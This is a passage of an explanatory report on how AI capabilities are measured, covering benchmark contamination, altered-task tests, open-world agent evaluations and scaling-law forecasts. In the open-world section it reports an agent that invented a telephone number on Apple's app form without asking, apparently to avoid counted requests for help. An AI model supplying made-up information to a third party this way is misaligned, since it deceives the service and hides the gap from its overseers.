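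Researchers evaluated 52 models on programming problems from different months. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 as a successor to GPT-4, did markedly worse on LeetCode problems from after its cutoff in late 2023. The base version of a large DeepSeek model fell from about 60% on LeetCode problems from May 2023 to about 0% on those from September. On AtCoder problems, however, all the models' scores stayed fairly stable, so contamination can vary by website even when the tasks are similar. GPT-4 Turbo's scores showed no significant change from month to month, but the same would be true of any model whose training data ended before May 2023, even if it had memorised many older problems.

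Jain and colleagues also found models that did well on the older HumanEval tasks but poorly on the new problems. One small DeepSeek model scored 60% on an improved version of HumanEval but 26% on *LiveCodeBench*'s easy problems. Most such models were openly available and had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further for particular tasks. Base models and closed commercial models, including GPT-4, did about equally well on both. This suggests that GPT-4's general coding ability is real, even though its scores on old contest problems were far too high.

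### New questions that match an old test

A date split requires problems that appeared steadily over several years, but most benchmarks came out all at once. For those, researchers can write new questions that closely match the old ones and compare the scores.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a counterpart to GSM8k, the widely used set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. People wrote GSM1k's 1,205 problems without help from language models, and the researchers matched the two sets on the estimated number of steps in a solution and the size of the answers.

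They then checked that the new problems were no harder. When they showed people four GSM8k problems and one from GSM1k, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two models that predated GSM8k each scored about the same on both sets. A model that scores lower on GSM1k has therefore probably learned something specific to GSM8k.

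The largest drops were about 8 percentage points. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, and several other families showed the pattern more weakly. The strongest models, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, hardly dropped. Even the models that dropped could solve new problems. Phi-2, a small model, lost 6 points but solved more than half of GSM1k.

Zhang and colleagues consider two explanations for the strong models' results. Their developers may have filtered the data more carefully, or the models may be good enough at arithmetic that having seen the test makes little difference. The researchers favour the second because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone.

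The second explanation also reconciles GSM1k with Codeforces. Suppose a model can solve a share *a* of new questions of a certain kind, and remembers the answers to a share *m* of the test questions, regardless of their difficulty. Its score on the test is then

score = *a* + *m*(1 − *a*)

Remembering answers only helps a model on questions it would otherwise get wrong. If a model can solve 95% of arithmetic problems unaided, remembering half the test adds only 2.5 points. On easy Codeforces problems, where GPT-4 solved 11.7% of new ones, remembering half would add 44 points. By this crude calculation, GPT-4 would have needed to remember about 79% of the older easy problems to reach its score of 81.4%. Contamination therefore inflates scores most on difficult tests, which are also the ones people use to compare the best models.

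Memorised questions did not account for all of the overfitting that GSM1k revealed. Zhang and colleagues measured how readily each model generated the text of GSM8k, a sign that it had seen the text in training. Models that generated it more readily tended to have larger drops in score from GSM8k to GSM1k, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops showed little sign of having seen the text. Its developers may have trained it on similar problems, or picked the version that did best on the benchmark.

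### Contamination in the models of 2025 and 2026

School arithmetic is now far too easy for newer models, and contamination has affected harder tests too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) is an audit of a benchmark that OpenAI created in 2024. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works.

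OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its model o3 could not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a function's name, and therefore rejected correct solutions. OpenAI selected these tasks because models failed them, so the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500.

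These faults should lower scores, whereas contamination should raise them. The two problems interact in SWE-bench Verified because a model that has memorized the original fix can also supply the details that an unfair test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter might have been added in a certain version of the software. It could have learned this from the project's public release notes without being trained on the benchmark.

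OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, over up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original fix or specific wording from the description for at least some tasks. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so nobody can calculate how much memorisation raised each model's score. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and the research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

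OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found less contamination. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. The best score had by then reached 80.3%, so models must have passed some of the broken tasks. They could do so because some tests accepted incomplete fixes.

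*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence of memorised tests. It covers four openly available base models and 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the reference answer, ignoring differences in spacing and capital letters.

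By this measure, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, leaked 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8k. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 9% and 0.8%. When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average across the benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it went from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek's average fell only from 78.0% to 76.5%. This correction is harsh, since ERNIE could presumably have solved some of the leaked questions unaided. However, it misses questions that a model has memorised but does not write out. The difference between the two models shows that developers can still keep most test questions out of the training data.

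Rewording the questions is another way to test for memorization, though the results are harder to interpret. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) tested six models on 100 MMLU questions and on reworded versions that referred to each question's main subject indirectly. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Two models each dropped 14.6 points, while GPT-4o did not drop.

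This is weak evidence. With 100 questions, a single score has a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way. An indirect description also requires an extra step of reasoning, so a model could do worse without having memorised anything. GPT-4o wrote the new versions, so they may have suited it better than the other models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original questions, barely better than guessing among four options, which suggests a fault in the test. Reddy and Karmakar's separate estimate that contamination adds about 4 points to MMLU scores comes from a formula with a fixed multiplier, not from a comparison of seen and unseen questions.

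### How much contamination explains

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the size of the effect in a controlled experiment, training copies of a small model on different data and testing them on six mathematics and science benchmarks. The copy trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5%. A second copy, whose training data included every benchmark question three times, averaged 53.3%, a gain of nearly 11 points from slightly fewer examples. A third, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%. A model may still fail a question it has seen in training, as the contaminated copy got only 40% on a 2024 mathematics contest whose questions it had seen three times.

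Besides exact copies, training data can contain examples that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 and found such duplicates for at least 76% of the Codeforces problems in their test set. They then applied OpenAI's 50-character check for GPT-4 to the Codeforces duplicates, and it removed only 6.5% of them. This does not show how many duplicates GPT-4's own data contained, but it confirms that the check could miss nearly all of them.

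Spiesberger and colleagues then trained models on reworded versions of some questions from a benchmark and tested them on the rest. At a realistic rate of about four duplicates per 10,000 training examples, accuracy on unseen questions from MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve, though Olmo 3 scored near chance on one of them, so a small gain there might not have shown. They call this "shallow generalization", meaning that the model gets better at one benchmark's kind of question without getting much better at the wider ability.

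This makes the GSM1k result less reassuring. New questions in the style of an old test can expose memorised answers, but a model trained on thousands of similar problems will also do well on them. GPT-4's small drop on GSM1k is good evidence that it could do that kind of school arithmetic, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of mathematical problems.

Contamination can explain why a model does worse on new questions than on old ones of the same type, and it probably explains most of the very large drop on Codeforces. But a bar exam would not test legal research even if every leaked question were removed, so contamination cannot explain why models that pass exams struggle with that research.

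## Microsoft's demonstrations with an early GPT-4, and tests with altered tasks

A tester who suspects that a model was trained on a test can write a new one. The best-known attempt to do this is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023), which a team at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, published about a week after OpenAI announced GPT-4. While OpenAI was still developing GPT-4, the team experimented with an early version that could not process images.

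### The unicorn and other invented tasks

The team asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language scientists use to draw diagrams with code. GPT-4 produced a crude but recognisable animal made of simple shapes. The team repeated the request over about a month, and the drawings improved as OpenAI continued to train the model. Because GPT-4 might have copied the code, the team also gave it an altered version of its drawing without the horn. GPT-4 put the horn back when asked. The team also asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes, and for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail.

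Bubeck and colleagues preferred such tasks to benchmarks for two main reasons. They could not see GPT-4's training data, so they had to assume it might include any existing benchmark. They also wanted to know how broad the model's abilities were and whether it could combine them, which questions on one subject do not reveal. They still used some scored tests. For programming, they used 100 problems posted on LeetCode after 8 October 2022, about a year after GPT-4's training cutoff, and reported roughly human-level results. This date-split test was weaker than those in the previous section, because LeetCode problems often come from real job interviews and may have been online before LeetCode posted them.

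The researchers concluded that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with broad abilities at or above the human level. Their caveats received much less attention than the paper's title. They called their approach somewhat subjective and informal, and conceded that it might not meet the standards of scientific evaluation. They warned that the released model, which OpenAI had trained further for safety, might give different answers. They also spent a chapter on failures of planning in arithmetic and writing, which they attributed to GPT-4 producing text one word at a time.

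### What one success can establish

A demonstration can prove that a model is able to do something. A model might guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, but it is very unlikely to draw a unicorn in code by luck, so one good drawing shows that GPT-4 could do it under the conditions of that test. Such a result is especially useful when people had thought the task out of reach.

It does not reveal how often the model succeeds. A model that draws a decent unicorn in only 5% of attempts still has a 5% chance of doing so at the first try, so one success in one attempt rules out only very low success rates. Selection makes matters worse. If a model succeeds with probability *p* at each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

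1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 10%, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is about 88%. A team that tries 20 times and prints only the best result will usually have a success to show, even though the model fails 90% of the time. Nothing suggests that Bubeck and colleagues worked this way, but for most of their examples they did not say how many attempts they made or how many failed. Outsiders could not check for themselves because they had no access to the early version.

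One success also does not show which variants of a task a model can manage. We expect a person who can draw a unicorn to be able to draw one upside down, though perhaps more slowly and less well. This expectation makes a single demonstration seem informative, but it may not hold for a language model.

### The same task with different rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested the launch version of GPT-4 and three other models on altered tasks. They took 11 tasks that models did well on and changed a rule in each without changing the general method of solving it. A model should do about as well under the new rule if it has learned the method, and worse if it has learned only the usual case.

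One of their items is 59 + 37 in base 11. The units are 9 + 7 = 16, which is one eleven and five left over, so we write 5 and carry 1. Then 5 + 3 + 1 = 9, and the answer is 95. Someone who added in base 10 instead would get 96. The researchers used only sums for which the two answers differ.

A model might fail such an item because it did not understand the instruction, so for each task Wu and colleagues added a simpler test of whether it understood the new rule. For base 11, they asked what number follows 11A (the answer is 120). The table gives GPT-4's results when the prompt told it to think step by step.

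| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule: correct | Changed rule: correct | Check of the changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out what a Python program prints | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
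| Locating three objects in a room | East and west swap places | 98.0% | 23.0% | 100% |
| Drawing an object in code | Upside down | 86.0% | 51.0% | 99.0% |
| Drawing logical conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

GPT-4 nearly always passed the check, so confusion about the rule can explain only a little of the drop. On chess it scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Its logic scores held up fairly well, and it beat chance on most tasks, so it had learned something that applied beyond the usual versions of the tasks.

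The drawing task bears most directly on the Microsoft demonstrations. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to draw 100 objects in a different drawing language, and banned the commands that would rotate a finished picture automatically. Four people judged each drawing. For objects that have a right way up, GPT-4 succeeded 93.1% of the time when drawing them upright, 44.0% upside down and 21.3% on their side. It drew a unicorn well enough upright, but struggled to produce anything meaningful when told to flip or rotate it.

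Wu and colleagues accept that some of the new tasks may be harder than the originals, because there is no objective measure of difficulty to match them on. A musician who has to name a note of a tune in an unusual key, for example, may recall it in the usual key first and then transpose it, which adds a step. But familiarity is a more likely cause than difficulty of the pattern across number bases. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, both of which programmers use, compared with 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11, which hardly anybody uses. Difficulty doesn't explain this pattern, since base 16 needs six digits beyond the usual ten and base 11 needs only one.

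Another objection is that people also do worse under unfamiliar rules. Wu and colleagues suspect that people would do about as well as usual if they had enough time, but they did not test any people. When the prompt included 16 worked examples, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 88.4% in base 9 and 86.9% in base 11. The low scores therefore understate what GPT-4 could do at its best, but they are a good guide to what a user would have got by simply stating the new rule.

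The gap could also be too small. Some of the changed tasks were probably in the training data, since people write about base 9 and draw objects upside down. Using conditions that are demonstrably rare can reduce this risk. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) does this for programming, with 80 problems in each of five obscure languages. These languages have between 340 and more than 60,000 times fewer projects on GitHub than Python. Any problem that can be solved in Python can also be solved in them, so only familiarity and convenience differ.

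The models that did best under the usual rules mostly did best under the changed rules too. Wu and colleagues do not conclude that GPT-4 merely recited, and they describe reasoning and reciting as ends of a continuum. In a demonstration, then, a model's success on one version of a task is weaker evidence that it will succeed on the next version than a person's success would be.

### Common and rare answers

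Wu and colleagues altered tasks that models did well. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the way models learn to try to predict where they will fail. "Autoregression" is the technical name for next-word prediction, and "embers" is a response to the "sparks" in the Microsoft paper's title. McCoy, Yao and colleagues argue that tests built around human abilities tend to reveal what models have in common with people and miss the weaknesses peculiar to models.

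They predicted that a model would do better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should not matter. Their reasoning uses Bayes' rule. A model that looks for the most probable output given an input is in effect looking for the output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

In a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, only one sentence can produce a given coded message. The first factor should therefore be zero for every other sentence, and the second should make no difference. But a model's estimates are imperfect. Suppose it gives the correct sentence a first factor of 0.9 and a similar but wrong sentence 0.1. If the wrong sentence is 20 times more common in ordinary text, the products are in the ratio 0.9 to 2, so the wrong sentence scores higher. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if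 the models did this calculation, not that they actually do it.

In one item, GPT-4 had to decode "Ygnn, kh vjga fqp'v eqog, uq dg kv" by moving each letter back two places, so that Y becomes W. The correct answer is "Well, if they don't come, so be it," but GPT-4 answered "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it." It decoded the same sentence correctly when the shift was 13 places. A 13-place shift is no simpler, but it is about 60 times more common online, where people use it to hide spoilers.

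To measure how the probability of the answer affects accuracy, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length to make a second set, and then shuffled the words to make a third, very improbable set. With the common cipher, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the improbable ones. When reversing a list of words, it got 97% right if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not. It translated 42% of sentences into the usual form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, and 23% into a rare variant. GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of a set of 1,000 words, so poor spelling does not explain the errors.

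These percentages come from a June 2023 version of GPT-4 given only plain requests. McCoy and colleagues point out that step-by-step prompts can raise accuracy substantially, and that GPT-4 seemed much better at reversing lists in ChatGPT than through the API. They therefore claim only that some cases are harder than others for a language model, not that it can't do the harder ones. Unlike a demonstration, that claim lets people predict which inputs are likely to cause errors.

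### Reasoning models and altered tasks

Since late 2024, developers have trained many models to work through a problem at length before answering. This training rewards correct solutions rather than likely text, so it might have removed these weaknesses. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated part of their study on o1-preview, OpenAI's first model of this kind. o1-preview did far better than GPT-4, especially on rare variants of tasks. It was right 99.9% of the time when asked to form a word from the second letters of other words instead of the first letters.

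o1-preview showed the same pattern, but more weakly. On the cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. The difference between common and rare tasks reappeared when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder, for example by asking the model to sort words that all began with the same letter. Even where accuracy was equal, o1-preview sometimes produced much more hidden reasoning for the rare variant, so two tasks can differ in difficulty even when the model scores near 100% on both.

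Nobody seems to have published a rerun of these two studies on the models of 2026, so the evidence on newer models comes from related tests. The worst results are from *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), in which researchers slightly changed the conditions of 158 school-level problems. Average scores fell by more than 50%, and often by more than 60% for strong reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Longer reasoning did not seem to help. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind report that reasoning models failed on simple generated problems in counting and logic, although they could solve others that required the same logic.

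How well a model handles an altered task depends heavily on the kind of alteration. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. In the simpler one, a model reads a program and works out what it would return if one value were different. In the other, the model must first infer a hidden value from what the program returned, then work out the effect of changing the input. Two reasoning models, o4-mini and QwQ-32B, were nearly perfect at the first kind in coding tasks but got less than half of the second right. Changing a stated rule, as Wu and colleagues did, is closer to the first kind, so reasoning models may well have closed much of the gap that GPT-4 showed.

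Chess provides a finer measure of familiarity. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave models 500 positions at each of three levels of familiarity. The most familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The intermediate ones came from random legal moves and were not in the database. The least familiar had pieces placed on the board at random. The researchers tested successive GPT models up to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and scored each move with a chess engine.

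Every model played worse as the positions became less familiar. When the pieces were placed randomly, models that did little or no reasoning played no better than a program choosing legal moves at random, and illegal moves became much more frequent. Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their best evidence, since the rules are the same in every position. This evidence is imperfect, because random placement probably leaves the player in check more often, which makes most moves illegal. More reasoning improved GPT-5's play, though each additional reasoning token helped less in unfamiliar positions. Claude and Gemini ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so the study provides little evidence of what they could do at full effort.

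*The Illusion of What If* (2026), the newest of these tests, has six leading models trace the consequences of imaginary premises in long written answers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came first and second, but all six were far from perfect. The models did better on scientific and technical premises than on others. Because these answers have no single correct form, the results are harder to interpret than a wrong answer to an addition problem.

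Together, the tests suggest that reasoning models can follow many changed rules that GPT-4 could not, but that unfamiliar material still reduces their accuracy or requires more effort from them. The size of the effect depends on the alteration, and nobody can yet predict it before running the test.

### Open-world evaluations

Altered tasks suit short problems with a definite answer. By 2026, developers and researchers wanted to know whether models could complete projects lasting days, and they went back to demonstrations, now with agents, models that use software tools over many steps with little supervision. An engineer at Anthropic had Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer, at a cost of about $20,000. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but the code it produced was less efficient than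 that from a standard compiler with its optimisations switched off. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics compared the result with what a competent specialist would build.

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues try to make such demonstrations more rigorous. The group includes Narayanan, who with Kapoor criticized GPT-4's exam scores, as discussed earlier in this report. An open-world evaluation, as they define it, gives an agent one or a few long, realistic tasks, usually involving live services or users. People may help the agent past incidental obstacles, and they then study its logs, the record of what it did. The researchers found that almost every published example lacked a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human help, public logs or a report of cost alongside results.

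Their own project, CRUX, began by asking an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, which involves certificates, a privacy policy, questionnaires and a review by Apple. Programming was the easy part, and the researchers wanted to see whether an agent could handle the paperwork. They used Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, a harness that let it control a Mac, and gave it accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. Before the real attempt, they did two dry runs without submitting anything to Apple.

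The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People stepped in five times. Four were due to Apple's rules or a harness crash, though the researchers admit that blaming the harness was a judgement call. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent asked for help when it could not find login details it had already received. Once prompted, it found another stored key and carried on.

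The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app took $25 of that, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being told to, the agent handed these checks to subsidiary agents and kept shorter notes, which cut the cost from $35 to $3 an hour.

Apple's form required a telephone number, and the agent made one up, choosing a number reserved for use in fiction. This was visible in the logs but not in the outcome. The agent had asked for help with the login details but did not ask for a telephone number. The researchers had told it that they would count avoidable requests for help, and they suspect that this encouraged it to invent the number. Apple approved the app anyway. It also missed a sound switch that did nothing and a screenshot with obvious formatting errors, so its approval was not much of a quality check.

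Kapoor and colleagues propose six rules for reporting such tests:

- State which capability the test measures and what would follow from a success.
- Record when, how and why people intervened.
- Analyse the agent's logs and publish them.
- Monitor the agent while it works, for instance with a second agent that flags anything odd.
- Do dry runs first.
- Report the cost along with the result.

The first three would have answered much of the criticism of the Microsoft study. If the researchers had published every attempt at the unicorn, readers could have calculated the success rate.

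Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, however, that one app cannot establish a success rate, no matter how thoroughly the test is documented. They recommend repeating the test where money allows and reporting how often the agent succeeds for a given budget. They also accept that two runs of one agent may differ more than runs of different agents, so their method cannot rank models. Others cannot repeat a run exactly, because websites and review queues change, and a later agent may find an account of the test online. Judging the results takes experts a lot of time, and even they may miss things in logs that can run to hundreds of millions of tokens.

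Apple raised no substantive objection to the app, so the researchers also did not see how the agent would have dealt with a rejection. But the result was enough for Kapoor and colleagues to warn Apple four weeks before they published their findings. If an agent can publish one app almost unaided, spammers may soon submit thousands. The setup took eight hours of work and $50, and they would need to do it only once. Whether the agent would succeed nine times in ten or only one matters little for this warning, because a spammer can try again.

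## OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's performance before training ended

The tests described so far needed a finished model, but OpenAI also tried to forecast some of GPT-4's results during training by extrapolating from much smaller models. A developer can try many settings on a small model but not on a run as large as GPT-4's, so OpenAI wanted training methods that behaved predictably as models grew. An accurate forecast would also be a sign that the large run was going as planned.

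OpenAI published forecasts of GPT-4's loss and its success at short programming tasks. Both were largely accurate, but neither covered the bar exam or the other results that made GPT-4 famous.

### The loss forecast

Loss, as explained earlier, measures how badly a model predicts the next token. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, which was not in the training data, with the formula

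L(C) = aCᵇ + c

*C* is the compute, or the amount of calculation used to train a model, and *L(C)* is the model's loss at the end of training. The constant *c* is the "irreducible" loss, which no amount of compute can remove, because even a perfect model could not predict what name a programmer will give to the next variable. The constant *a* sets the size of the remaining loss, and *b*, a negative number, sets how quickly that part shrinks as compute grows. A power law is a relationship in which one quantity depends on a fixed power of another, and a scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its scale.

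OpenAI trained small models by the same method as GPT-4, using at most 1/10,000 of its compute for each, and chose the *a*, *b* and *c* that best fitted their losses. It measured compute in units of GPT-4's own, so *C* was 1 for GPT-4 and its predicted loss was *a* + *c*. Such a curve falls slowly: if *b* were −0.05, a value chosen here for illustration, increasing compute 10,000 times would multiply the reducible part of the loss by 10,000^(−0.05), or about 0.63.

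OpenAI made this forecast shortly after the training run began, without using any partial results. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the predicted curve, though OpenAI published a graph and did not give a number for the error. The extrapolation was long by the standards of published research. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, a 2026 paper on related methods, describes work by Brandfonbrener and colleagues that extrapolated to about 20 times the training compute. However, they were predicting loss on one dataset from loss on another, which is harder.

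A loss forecast is little help in knowing what the model can do. Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, most of which are routine, so two models with the same loss could differ in whether they can find a particular bug.

### The coding forecast

OpenAI therefore also forecast results on HumanEval's Python tasks, which automatic tests mark. The formula was

−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = αC^(−k)

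The pass rate is the share of attempts by a model trained with compute *C* that pass a problem's tests. The logarithm is natural, and E_P is the average over a set of problems *P*. The positive constants *α* and *k* come from fitting the curve to smaller models, which here had at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the minus sign makes the left-hand side positive. The left-hand side is zero if the model always passes and grows as the model fails more often.

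In an invented example, *k* is 0.1 and the left-hand side is 2 for a small model. With a thousand times as much compute, the left-hand side falls by a factor of 1,000^0.1, or almost exactly 2, to 1. These values correspond to pass rates of e^(−2) ≈ 14% and e^(−1) ≈ 37%, so a typical problem would go from about one success in seven attempts to more than one in three.

"Typical" here means the geometric mean, which can differ a lot from the ordinary average that benchmarks report. Two problems with pass rates of 37% each have a mean log pass rate of −1, but so do two problems with pass rates of 100% and 14%, whose ordinary average is 57%. Accurately forecasting the mean log pass rate is therefore not the same as forecasting GPT-4's published HumanEval score of 67%.

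OpenAI left out the 15 hardest of HumanEval's 164 problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published the graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI said the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. It also noted that performance on an individual problem may occasionally get worse as models grow, so the formula can be used to predict how GPT-4 will do on a group of problems but not which ones it will solve.

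OpenAI left out the hardest problems because it could not fit a curve to them. If a small model never solves a problem, its measured pass rate is zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every small model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It hypothesised that the same law held for all the problems, but it could not check this. The method thus works for skills that small models already show to a slight degree, but people who worry about dangerous capabilities mostly want to know about skills that small models do not show at all.

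OpenAI says that it registered the coding predictions before training finished, using only information available before training began. Outsiders learned of the predictions at the same time as the results, so they have to rely on the company's account of the timing. OpenAI said it would register predictions for various capabilities before training future large models, and hoped that other developers would do the same.

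### A trend that reversed

OpenAI's example of a capability that remained hard to predict comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In Hindsight Neglect, one of the winning tasks, a model reads about a bet and has to judge whether taking it was the right decision. Accepting a 90% chance of losing $100 for a 10% chance of winning $10 is a bad decision even if the person happens to win, but a model that judges by the outcome would call it the right one.

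Accuracy on this task had fallen as OpenAI's earlier models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend and did well. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted an especially poor result. Fitting a simple power law more carefully would not have helped, because such a curve cannot fall and then rise.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

Hindsight Neglect was one task, but researchers had already collected dozens of cases in which larger models could suddenly do something smaller ones could not. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of score against compute, the line stays near random guessing and then climbs well above it. They argue that such an ability cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

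Their examples include adding and subtracting three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, scored close to zero if they were trained with less than about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and scores rose sharply from that point. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, and models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better.

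The most instructive case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given a single worked example. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame, and proposed trying a different kind of network. But Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design, scored above chance once Google scaled it up to about eight times GPT-3's compute. The people who knew GPT-3 best had therefore drawn the wrong conclusion from its lack of improvement with scale.

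Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue instead, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the models improve gradually and the scoring makes the improvement look sudden. For example, if a test gives credit only when all ten tokens of an answer are right, and the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of getting credit is *p*¹⁰.

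| Accuracy per token | Answers fully right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The model makes half as many errors in the second row as in the first, but its score barely rises. As per-token accuracy increases from 0.80 to 0.99, the score rises from 11% to 90%. A researcher who counted wrong tokens instead would see steady progress throughout.

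Schaeffer and colleagues supported this with a survey of BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. One requires the answer to match a target exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. According to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), 25 of 29 scoring rules showed no emergence. Small test sets can also make a rare ability look absent. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

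The argument may also explain why OpenAI's coding forecast worked. Since log(*p*¹⁰) = 10 log *p*, taking the logarithm of the pass rate undoes the compounding and gives a quantity that can change smoothly. But the method needs a pass rate high enough to measure. At a per-token accuracy of 0.30, a model would get a ten-token answer right about once in 170,000 attempts, and few testers would try that often.

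### Replies to the mirage argument

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They warned that exact matching could hide gradual improvement, and on six BIG-bench tasks they found that loss improved even among small models whose scores were still near chance. They considered exact matching an incomplete explanation, because abilities also appeared suddenly in classification tasks, where errors can't accumulate over a long answer. They also couldn't tell from the loss at what scale the scores would start to rise.

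That last point holds despite the mirage argument. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the work fully ruled out emergence, since it did not explain how to predict when a score would rise abruptly. A user who needs a correct sum also has little use for nine correct digits out of ten. All-or-nothing scoring is often the right way to decide whether a model is useful or dangerous, even if it may be a poor way to study how models learn.

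Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for jumps in performance that remain when the scoring is smooth. They tested models at intermediate points in training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar Chinese benchmark. They measured accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answers. All three stayed flat until the training loss fell below a certain threshold, then improved. This is partly encouraging because developers can forecast loss, but someone must first find the threshold for each task, which requires a model that has already passed it.

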